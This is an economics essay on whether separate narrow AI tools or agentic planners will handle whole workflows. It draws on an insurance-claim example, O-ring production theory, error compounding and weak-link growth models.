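# Can separate narrow AI tools be joined to do whole jobs? Integration costs, coordination costs and the case for agents

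## The argument and its parts

Most AI software that firms use does one kind of job. It might read the figures off an invoice, transcribe a phone call or score a card payment for fraud risk, and then a person or another program uses the result. An AI agent is instead given an objective, works out what has to be done, does it, and changes course when something goes wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the economy will run mostly on large collections of single-purpose tools or on agents, and the answer matters for business and for the risks of AI.

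One argument for agents is that useful work tends to come in long runs of connected tasks and joining separate tools is expensive, so whoever builds a system that can handle the whole run should earn far more than whoever sells the pieces. This argument combines three claims: that the gaps between tools are costly, that AI must therefore cover whole runs of steps, and that it must do so as a single goal-directed agent. Someone could accept that the gaps are costly and still think that ordinary software, or a good clerk, should fill them.

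### One insurance claim

A washing-machine hose bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. The owner, call her Dana, files a claim on her insurer's website with some photographs, a plumber's invoice and a quote for a new floor. (Dana is invented, but the kinds of tool her insurer uses are real.) Before she gets any money, somebody or something has to:

1. open the claim and file the documents;
2. extract the dates and amounts from the invoice and the quote;
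3. check that her policy was in force and covers burst hoses;
4. choose a claims handler with the right experience;
5. estimate the loss from the photographs;
6. score the claim for signs of fraud;
7. decide whether to pay, and how much;
8. send the money.

Each line is a *step*, the smallest unit of work considered here. Together, the steps form a *workflow*, an ordered set of steps that must all be done before the work produces anything of value. So even a perfectly extracted invoice is no use to Dana until the other steps are done.

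Suppose the insurer has a *narrow tool* at steps 2, 4, 5 and 6, meaning an AI system that does one kind of step and does not decide what happens next. Insurers do buy and build AI this way. NAIC (2023), the association of US state insurance regulators, surveyed insurers and found separate models for triage, assigning claims, estimating losses from images, fraud, and approval or denial. Companies had mostly developed the triage and assignment models themselves, while the image models tended to come from outside suppliers. Over 60% of the image models supported a human decision. In Europe, EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, found that 64% of the generative AI uses insurers reported were back-end aids, such as extracting data from invoices or drafting emails.

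On Dana's claim, the extraction tool reads the date on the plumber's invoice as 1 March instead of 11 March. Dana reported the leak on the 9th, so the repair appears to predate the damage and the fraud model returns a high score. The image model, which runs in a supplier's own window, estimates the cost of the floor at $1,300, but the quote is for $2,100. The handler opens the invoice, corrects the date and reruns the fraud score. She phones Dana about the quote and learns that the floorboards continue into the hallway, which nobody photographed. She then looks up the policy in a different system, copies the estimate across, and decides the claim.

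The tools worked, apart from one wrong digit. The handler was kept busy by the *hand-offs*, the points where work passes from one worker or system to another. The time she spends there passing on context, checking results and repairing errors is a *coordination cost*, which the insurer pays on every claim. *Integration cost* is the expense of making a tool work with the data, software, rules and people around it, and of keeping it working when any of those change. CIOL's *OutSystems Brings Agentic AI Into Insurance Claims Processing* says that in car insurance the facts of one accident are often scattered across the policy, claims and billing systems and those of outside companies. It also reports that 39% of insurers' IT leaders named integration with existing systems as a challenge, though the figure comes from a survey by OutSystems, which sells a product for the problem.

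A made-up example shows how these costs reduce the savings. Suppose each of the eight steps takes a person ten minutes, or eighty minutes in all. Tools that do four of the steps should save forty minutes. But if each tool also adds five minutes of reading, copying and correcting, the saving drops to twenty minutes, so automating half the steps removes only a quarter of the labour.

A *checkpoint* is a point where a person checks AI output before the work goes on, and the handler in the story passes through one after nearly every tool. The insurer could instead have AI do the extraction, the cover check, the estimate and the fraud score in a row, with the handler checking only at the end. Those steps would form an *AI chain*. She would have fewer checkpoints, but the misread date would have passed through the whole chain before she could see it.

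### The four premises

The argument for agents then runs as follows.

1. Much of the economic value that AI has yet to capture lies in whole workflows.
2. AI that covers only some of the steps captures much less than a proportional share of that value.
3. Joining narrow tools together is costly.
4. An agentic planner avoids much of that cost.

So firms have a strong incentive to build agentic planners.

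An *agentic planner* is an AI system that makes and carries out plans towards an objective, using a model of the world. The definition comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It is looser than everyday talk of "agents" in that the system doesn't need to have long-term goals or plan all the time. But it is stricter in that a system that merely writes out a plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't choosing its outputs in order to bring the objective about. A chatbot that lists the eight steps of Dana's claim would not qualify for this reason. A system that drew up the list in order to settle the claim, called the tools, noticed the clash of dates and went back to the invoice would come much closer to qualifying.

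The second premise does not depend on the third. Even if the insurer could connect its tools at no cost, a claim that waits three days in a queue for step 7 would not be settled much sooner if the other steps were instant. Economists call such a step a *weak link* or bottleneck. Poor quality at one step can have a similar effect. In *O-ring production*, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole job.

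The first three premises give no reason to prefer a planner over other ways of connecting tools. If the value lies in whole workflows and connecting separate tools is expensive, then a better way to connect them is needed, and a planner is one candidate. Eric Drexler's model of *comprehensive AI services*, which treats general AI capability as a growing set of bounded services, is an alternative. The argument therefore depends on the claim that planners connect tools at lower cost than anything else would.

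The conclusion is part of a longer argument about AI risk. Carlsmith sets out six premises that lead from the feasibility of advanced AI to existential catastrophe. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and an understanding of how power works. He thinks the strongest reason to expect such systems is that they would be useful. The argument from workflows is one way to explain why they would be useful, but it supports only the expectation of agentic planning, and he allows that several specialised systems might do the planning together.

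### Point solutions and system solutions

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, distinguish *point solutions* from *system solutions*. A point solution is a machine that takes over a task in an existing workflow, while a system solution needs new workflows before it is worthwhile. Goldfarb says in IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* that a firm usually gets "what you've always done, but a little bit better" from a point solution.

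Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's usual example of a point solution is fraud detection. Banks were already predicting which transactions were fraudulent, so a better predictor could replace the old one. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, they observe that fraud detection in finance improved while the overall workflow changed little. Their contrasting example, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, is an online shop that ships goods before the customer has ordered them, which needs a different kind of business around the prediction.

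Whether a machine will work as a point solution depends heavily on how the step it takes over connects to the others. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast independent tasks, such as laundry, which washing machines could take over without much else changing, with the "integral task", which is closely tied to the rest of a firm's work. To get the full benefit of barcode scanning in the 1970s, shops also needed inventory software, staff training and suppliers who would print the codes on their packaging, even though scanning looked like a small change at the till.

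A small model in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, shows how an excellent tool at one step can be worth nothing. One manager at a retailer decides what to recommend to a customer and a second decides what to stock. A correct recommendation is worth α on its own, and stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ. A larger prize, β, which exceeds α + γ, comes only when both are right. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how *modular* the firm is, that is, how far each decision can pay off without the other:

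R = m × (α if the recommendation is right + γ if the stock matches) + (1 − m) × (β if both hold)

Without AI, the first manager always recommends the bestseller, which is right with probability ρ, and the second can reliably stock to match. The expected return is m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ. Suppose the first manager then gets a perfect prediction of what each customer wants. If she follows the predictions, her recommendations are always correct but vary by customer, and her colleague, who cannot see them, keeps stocking for the bestseller. The return changes by m(1 − ρ)(α − γ). This change is zero in a tightly coupled firm, where m is 0. It is negative where matching stock is worth more than a good recommendation (γ > α), and she should then ignore the tool. If the two managers can communicate, the gain becomes (1 − ρ)(mα + (1 − m)β), which is largest in the tightly coupled firm.

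With ρ = 0.6, α = 10, γ = 6 and β = 30, and no communication, the perfect tool adds 1.6 to a fully modular firm and nothing to a fully coupled one. With communication, it adds 4 to the modular firm and 12 to the coupled one. The paper's example of a modular case is Amazon, since a shopper may buy a second-best recommendation if it is in stock. Its example of a coupled case is the clothing service StitchFix, since a customer sends back clothes she doesn't want, however well the company procured and shipped them.

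This is good support for the idea that partial coverage can capture less than its share, but much weaker support for agents. Communication in the model is free, and it could represent a weekly meeting or a shared database just as well as an AI system that makes both decisions.

Disagreements within an organization can also be an obstacle. Agrawal and his co-authors give the example of a hospital that gets an AI system for predicting heart attacks, using payoffs they call back-of-the-envelope. For a patient with a 15% risk, doctors and administrators both prefer to begin with a cheap stress test. At 99%, both prefer to go straight to cardiac catheterization, an invasive and definitive test. At 50% they disagree: the doctors' payoff is higher with the stress test first ($125,450 against $122,000), and the administrators' is higher without it ($9,250 against $8,557.50). A better predictor moves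 some patients into the range where the two groups disagree, so the hospital might decline a tool that helps patients to avoid the conflict. It is hard to see how a planner would settle this, since the dispute is over whose payoffs should count.

Point solutions and system solutions also don't correspond exactly to tools and agents. VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential*, an interview with the three economists, classes AI for processing insurance claims as a point solution. The system solution is for insurers to use AI to predict and reduce risks. For Dana, that might mean a cheap sensor that shuts off the water, so that there is no claim to process. The interview also contains a warning against dismissing narrow tools. Verafin, a Canadian firm whose product predicts fraud, sold to Nasdaq for $2.75 billion in 2020, and the economists expected many more opportunities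 of that kind.

### Who or what decides the next step

Every workflow has an *orchestrator* that decides which step or tool comes next. It can be a person, fixed software or an AI system, and the German insurer Allianz has something close to each of the three.

In Allianz's Insurance Copilot, a person is the orchestrator. The software searches, summarises and flags, and Allianz says the claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. The handler's role is roughly that of Dana's handler, with better tools. This arrangement requires little of the surrounding systems, because a person can read any screen and phone anybody, but the insurer pays for the handler's time on every claim.

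Allianz's automated processing of simple, high-volume claims looks more like fixed software. Text recognition reads the uploaded invoice, models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and uncertain cases go to a person. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, and simple ones were paid within hours. This sequence doesn't seem to need a planner. The cost comes from connecting the systems and writing the rules at the start, and then from handling cases the rules don't fit.

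Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, uses an AI orchestrator to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how one such claim is processed. A planner agent starts the workflow, monitored by a security agent. Other agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, and another works out the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for a person, who decides on payment. In the terms above, this is an AI chain with one checkpoint. Allianz says that a claim reaches the final review in under five minutes and that the whole process takes from hours to a day. It gives the earlier time as "four days or more" in one article and "around seven days" in the other. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for the person and the payment.

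These are a company's own figures about its own product, and they compare Nemo with the slow manual process that came before it. The fourth premise requires the planner to beat not only a set of disconnected tools but also both a person with good tools and a well-made script, after counting the cost of building it, checking it and fixing its mistakes. For spoiled-food claims that is far from obvious, since a script could probably check the cover, the weather and the fraud score in the same order every time. Insurers have made little use of agents so far. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, a law firm's summary of the European findings, counts 84 agentic uses among 957, most of them in early development.

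The planner's advantage should be greatest where nobody can write down the order of steps in advance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a single corporate loss can produce thousands of pages of notices, reports and letters. What the handler should ask next depends on what she has just read. Mistakes also cost most in these claims. Allianz says it plans to use Nemo to automate small claims so that its staff have more time for complex ones.

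## Theory: when the quality of steps multiplies

The misread date on Dana's invoice led to a misleading fraud score, although the fraud model worked correctly. In a lot of work, a mistake at one step can undo what other people and machines did well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models such work by multiplying the qualities of the steps together. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

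### Multiplying qualities

Kremer gives each worker a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, once that worker has done a step. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty and does the rest perfectly. It could equally describe someone who takes 5% off the value every time. If there are n steps and a perfect product is worth 1, then on average

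output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

(The full equation also has terms for capital and for the scale of production, which make no difference to what follows.)

If a workflow has ten steps, each with a quality of 0.95, its output is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so a team that makes few mistakes still loses about 40% of the value. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the output is 0.5. Average quality is 0.95 in both cases, so the average alone doesn't determine the output. Multiplying also magnifies small differences in skill. Ten steps at 0.99 give about 0.90, which is about 50% more than ten steps at 0.95. Kremer used this effect to help explain why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries.

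A firm gains more from improving one step when the other steps are better. Raising one step's quality from 0.95 to 1 adds 0.05 to the output if the other nine are perfect, about 0.03 if they are at 0.95, and only 0.0001 if they are at 0.5. So the firms with the best workers at nine steps will pay the most for an excellent worker at the tenth, and people of similar skill end up working together. David Autor, a labour economist whom *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, applied this reasoning to automation in 2015. He argued that if machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the people who do the remaining steps become more valuable.

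Two of Kremer's assumptions matter a good deal for AI. He assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, so an error at one step doesn't make an error at another more likely. He also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

In his model, a waiter's work could count as one step of quality 0.97 or, if ordering, serving and payment are separate, as three steps of about 0.99 each. The output is the same either way. Adding steps means making a product with more that can go wrong, such as a car instead of a bicycle, rather than splitting the same work among more people. He sees no reason why mistakes should become more likely if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. So he treats hand-offs as harmless, whereas the argument for agents assumes they are expensive.

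### Moving the freed time to other steps

In Kremer's basic model, each worker does one step. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the same multiplication to the tasks within one person's job. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, she can spend the freed time on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

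The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how the model works. There are n tasks, and the worker has h hours. If she spends some number of hours on a task, its quality is that number multiplied by a, her productivity. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ (theta), costs a rent of r per task, and takes none of her time. The tasks are all alike, so she does best by dividing her hours equally. Without machines, her output is (a × h/n)ⁿ. With machines at k of the tasks, it becomes

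output = θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first part comes from the machines and the second from the worker, who now has more hours for each task she still does.

Comparing the two expressions shows that, leaving the rent aside, automating a task can raise output even if the machine is much worse at it than the worker was. If one task out of three is automated, the machine has to be at least 44% as good as the worker was at that task. For one task out of ten, the minimum is 39%, and it never drops below about 37% however many tasks there are.

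In this example, whose numbers are invented and come from neither paper, the quality of a step equals the hours spent on it, up to a maximum of 1. A claims handler has 1.5 hours for three steps. She spends half an hour on each, so the output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A machine then takes over one step at a quality of 0.4, which is below her 0.5. She can now spend 45 minutes on each of the other two, so the output rises 80%, to 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.225.

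The same sums for machines of different quality give these outputs:

| Machine quality | No steps automated | One step | Two steps | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.360 | 0.216 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.450 | 0.640 | 0.512 |

Automating one step beats automating none once the machine's quality passes about 0.22. Automating two steps beats automating one only when the quality passes 0.5625. The second threshold is higher because the handler does the remaining steps better once the first is automated. Goldfarb makes the same point in a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, where he says the next machine has to outperform a person who now gives all her attention to the few tasks left.

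Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the focus mechanism. First, a firm can't assess each task separately, because automating one changes the gain from automating the others. Second, adoption can come in jumps even when machines improve smoothly, and a firm may have to automate several tasks together. Third, a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of her job.

The table has no case where the insurer should use either two machines or none, but charging rent can create such a case. Suppose the handler has only one hour for her three steps and each machine rents for 0.1. Without machines, output is 0.037. At a machine quality of 0.45, one machine leaves 0.0125 after rent and two leave 0.0025, so the insurer uses none. At a quality of 0.5, one machine leaves 0.025, still worse than none, but two leave 0.05. A slight improvement in the machines therefore moves the insurer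 from automating nothing to automating two of the three steps. An insurer that tried one machine first would lose money on it and might well conclude that the technology wasn't ready.

This is a reason to automate several steps together, but two separate narrow tools would work as well as one system. The steps needn't be next to each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also predicts jumps in automation, but derives them from AI chains, where the order of the steps matters.

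The machine won't necessarily raise the income of the handler with 1.5 hours. Before it arrives, a little extra time from her adds output at a rate of 0.25 per hour. With a machine of quality 0.4, the rate rises to 0.30, but with one of quality 0.3 it falls to 0.225, even though total output still rises. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risks to the separate tasks in a job, overstate how many people AI will displace when the tasks depend on one another. A study cited in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this some support. It found that average exposure to AI reduced the demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, as workers moved to the remaining work.

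All of this requires the worker to have something useful to do with the freed time. On the podcast, co-host Seth Benzell doubted that workers always do. A basketball player has to be tall and agile, he said, and if a machine took care of the height, the player wouldn't become more agile. He thought some doctors might likewise be no better with patients for having more time with them. Goldfarb replied that machines take over tasks, not skills, and that doctors who spend less time on diagnosis will spend more with patients. If current doctors are not suited to that, he added, there is room for a new kind of medical professional.

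If Benzell is right that the handler's other two steps stay at 0.5 however long she spends on them, the machine of quality 0.4 cuts output from 0.125 to 0.1. The gain also disappears if she has to spend more than about 23 of her 90 minutes checking the machine's work. She also may not spend the time where the firm wants it. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, shows that an hourly contract can set a minimum time for a task but can't stop a worker from giving extra time to the tasks she likes. A firm might then automate an enjoyable task partly to stop her from spending time on it.

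There is little evidence that the quality of tasks multiplies. *O-Ring Production Networks* found that skill-intensive firms in Turkey tend to trade with each other, the kind of matching Kremer's model predicts, but that finding concerns firms and their suppliers. Goldfarb, when asked how strongly the tasks within a single job depend on one another, said he suspected that it varies a lot between jobs and that there isn't good data yet.

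### Errors over a long run of steps

Step accuracies multiply in the same way no matter who or what does the steps. Suppose an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its own mistakes. It would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and 69 steps about half the time. To complete 100-step jobs correctly 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

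A set of narrow tools with the same quality at each step would also finish 37% of the jobs, so the agent gains nothing here just by doing all the steps. To finish more, it has to be better at the individual steps or at finding and repairing errors.

In Kremer's model, longer workflows also become worthwhile as reliability improves. Firms choose the number of tasks, n, and Kremer assumes that the value of each task, B(n), rises with n at a diminishing rate. A firm should keep adding tasks until the proportional gain from one more, B′(n)/B(n), falls to −log q, the proportional loss from one more chance of a mistake. If B(n) is the square root of n, for instance, the best number of tasks is about 10 when q is 0.95 and about 50 when q is 0.99. So we might expect unreliable AI to do short jobs and more reliable AI to take on long ones, even if the cost of joining tools stays the same.

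The figure of 0.37 holds only if nobody catches a mistake before the end, and in many jobs somebody can. In a second version of Kremer's model, the steps happen in order, and workers can spot a defect and stop working on it. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. The best workers do the last steps, because a mistake there ruins work that is already worth more. For an insurer, this is an argument for letting AI do the early steps and having an experienced person decide whether to pay.

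How much checking helps depends on how soon an error comes to light and how much work it spoils. Here is the average number of steps that it takes to get one correct 100-step job, if each step succeeds 99% of the time and the checks are free and always right:

| When an error comes to light | What has to be done again | Steps per correct job |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The whole job | 273 |
| At once | The whole job | 173 |
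| At a check after every ten steps | Those ten steps | 111 |
| At once | That one step | 101 |

The agent makes mistakes equally often in all four rows. When mistakes are found quickly and take little effort to fix, an error rate that looked disastrous adds about 1% to the work.

Quick repairs kept failures from slowing production much at a factory that makes electric motors. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot there carried out 324 insertion-and-soldering operations in a little over five hours and failed twice. At that failure rate, it would complete 324 operations in a row without a failure only about 13% of the time. But each failure took about 47 seconds to fix, so the two together added roughly 0.5% to the production time. A bad solder joint on one motor also doesn't damage the next motor. Mistakes in office work are often harder to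 fix. An insurer can rerun a fraud score, for example, but can't easily recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

Software also weakens the assumption that quantity can't replace quality, because running a step three times and taking the majority answer costs little. If each attempt is right 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time, and the chance of getting all ten steps of a workflow right rises from 60% to 93%. But the attempts often won't be independent. A model that misreads a smudged date on an invoice may well misread it the same way three times, and voting won't correct that error.

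The same problem affects checks. If a checker catches and corrects nine in ten of the agent's errors, the error rate at each step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 0.37 to 0.90. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and catches only half of the errors, the chance rises only to 0.61. Consistent errors can also mislead a human checker, since three documents with the same wrong date look more convincing than one.

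Multiplying the average success rate across steps can also give too low an estimate if errors are concentrated in a few claims. Suppose nine claims in ten are easy and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, but it gets only 90.9% right on the hard tenth. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes about 81% of all the 100-step claims correctly, instead of 37%, because most of its mistakes fall on the hard claims. People still have to handle nearly all of those. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't reveal whether the remaining cases cost more than average to handle.

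### What follows for the four premises

The O-ring model bears most directly on the premise that AI covering only some of the steps captures much less than a proportional share of the value. Suppose a job has ten steps of equal quality and perfect tools take over four of them. If each step started at a quality of 0.95, the four tools capture 34% of the gain from perfect tools at all ten, close to the proportional 40%. If the steps started at 0.8, the tools capture 17%, and at 0.5 only about 1.5%. So the premise is strongest where people do the remaining steps badly.

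Even when the quality of steps multiplies, a narrow tool can capture much more or much less than its share of the possible gain, depending on how the worker uses the time it saves. If the handler spends that time on her other two steps, a perfect machine at one of the three raises the output from 0.125 to 0.5625, which is half of the possible gain from a third of the steps. If she does nothing useful with the time, the output rises only to 0.25, which is 14% of the possible gain.

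The model is less useful for estimating how much of the value that AI has yet to capture lies in whole workflows, because it assumes that every step has to go well and doesn't measure how much work is like that. Imas gives a reason why firms might pay more for complete coverage in some jobs. If a $10 million system automates one task out of twenty, the firm still needs the worker for the other nineteen. If it automates the last task that a person still does, the firm saves the whole wage. In the table of machine qualities above, machines of quality 0.8 at all three steps produce 0.512, compared with 0.640 when the handler keeps one step. If her 1.5 hours cost more than the lost 0.128 of output is worth, and the third machine is cheap, the insurer does better without her. Imas expects this to matter most in jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, and much less for management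 consultants.

The model doesn't support the premises that joining tools is costly and that an agentic planner avoids the cost. Hand-offs do no damage in Kremer's version, and in Gans and Goldfarb's the machine's work reaches the worker without any effort from her. The closest thing to an argument for combining the steps is Kremer's remark that firms sometimes take over their suppliers' work because they can't buy good enough inputs. McDonald's couldn't buy good enough beef in Russia and wasn't allowed to import it, so it arranged its own beef production. He adds that such a firm is then exposed to breakdowns anywhere along a longer chain. A company selling AI might extend its product to neighbouring steps for the same reason and with the same risk. But McDonald's didn't need the same people to raise the cattle and run the restaurants, and an AI company could likewise control every step without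 giving them all to a single planner.

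## Theory: weak links in the whole economy

Even if AI settled Dana's claim instantly and for free, she would still have to wait for someone to lay a new kitchen floor. Scarce work limits the output of a whole economy in the same way, however cheap other work becomes. Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of the steps in one product. Growth economists instead combine the amounts of all the tasks in the economy, and one number in their formula determines how far more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

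### A formula for weak links

That number is the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If data entry becomes 1% cheaper relative to floor-laying, people increase their relative use of it by σ percent. When σ is below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, so data entry takes up a smaller share of spending, and no amount of data entry can replace the floor-layer.

In symbols, total output Y depends on the outputs of the separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with weights α for their importance:

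Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …, so the terms add up like the stages of a journey. A faster plane shortens the flight but not the queue at the airport. If two equally important tasks each start at 1, output is 1. Doing ten times as much of one task raises output to only 1.82, and no increase in that task alone can raise it above 2.

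The general result takes a few lines. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of some tasks, which today make up a share s of all costs. In competitive markets, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. As the output of the AI tasks grows, their part of the sum shrinks to nothing, because a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. What remains is (1 − s) of the old sum. To turn the sum back into output, we raise it to the power σ/(σ−1), so output grows by a factor of

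(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country 1/0.98 times as rich, or about 2% richer. Unlimited output of half of all tasks, by cost, would make it twice as rich. The factor for other values is:

| Share of costs that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
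| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the one-third row to represent AI that can do anything a remote worker does at a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and the paper assumes that half of this, or one third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. At the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth. A Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published a related essay by Jones, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), gives a gain of 19% from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

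These calculations leave everyone else's work unchanged, but people who lost their jobs to AI would look for other work, much as the claims handler spent her freed time on her other steps. If every task used only labour, and the displaced half of the workforce could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would quadruple at a σ of 0.5 instead of doubling. The actual gain is presumably somewhere in between, since a claims handler can't quickly become a floor-layer.

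The results also depend heavily on σ. Nobody can observe it directly, but economists have often measured how easily firms replace workers with machines. According to Jones and Tonetti, a meta-analysis puts that elasticity at about 0.3, and recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as a ceiling for σ because the estimates include the effect of tasks moving from people to machines. At 0.7, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by about 2.6, far more than a gain of a fifth.

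Computers provide some evidence for a low value. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from roughly 4.3% to 3.0%. The share rose in the late 1990s, which also fits the model, because putting machines to new uses raises their share while making them cheaper lowers it.

### Seventy years of automation

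Jones and Tonetti also use the model to work out how much automation contributed to past growth. They look at growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that additional labour and equipment don't explain. In US private business, it was 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

In the model, a firm does each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. It switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch doesn't raise productivity immediately. The gain comes later, because machines improve at the task faster than people would have.

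To estimate how much faster, the authors needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which the official industry data don't show. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches sources and compiles reports. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, limited to tasks that existed in 1950 and that a person could do. They then asked what percentage of each task was automated in various years, and averaged the answers. On this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

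Combining this rate with the official data, and assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, Jones and Tonetti infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They then calculate what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the historical rate at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen to almost nothing (it was actually 42% in 2023), and further improvements at those tasks would have added little to productivity.

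The losses are smaller for single industries, which Jones and Tonetti freeze only in 1987: 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for both retail and software, and 20% for computers. The direction of the finding seems more believable than its size. The 87% drops to 57% with σ at 0.1. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest advantage for machines that the method can establish drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and they report no figure for the lost growth. Their January 2026 draft called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. They still describe the numbers as preliminary, and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

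### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, the authors add a loop in which part of output pays for research. The research produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the "history continues" simulation, machines keep their 3.6-point advantage. In the "computer industry" simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, where the advantage was 9.5 points.

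If past trends continue, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. A real economy can't have infinite income, so the model no longer applies at that point.

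The model also has three versions of what happens to the last tasks. Machines eventually do all of them, people keep 3% forever, or the human share shrinks without reaching zero. If past trends continue, income looks the same in all three versions for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but falls to 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks, which is the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

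The simulation results are still changing. In January, the first simulation had income 19% above trend in 2060. A chart in the March draft showed gains over trend of 3%, 13% and 35%, and Jones's slides for a talk in May changed these to 4%, 15% and 38%. The computer-industry simulation changed more. Growth in that simulation now reaches 13%, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates this to 2040.

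*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the essay that accompanies the talk, accepts that AI may speed up growth but argues that most of the weak links have to be removed first. Jones adds that harm might come sooner, because damaging just one link in a chain can have severe consequences. Someone could misuse an AI that is superb only at software to attack the financial system while other bottlenecks still hold back AI's benefits.

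### Objections to the slow version

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation across tasks in a fixed pattern. In the model, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at everything, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because the money is there. He wrote about the January draft, but the March version has the same structure. He is right about the incentive, since the model itself predicts that the remaining tasks take up more of total spending as other tasks become cheap. How much difference this makes depends on whether bottlenecks persist because they are neglected or because they are hard. Jones's example of self-driving cars suggests that they are hard, because the work has gone on for more than 20 years since the DARPA race of 2005 even though the reward for success was always enormous.

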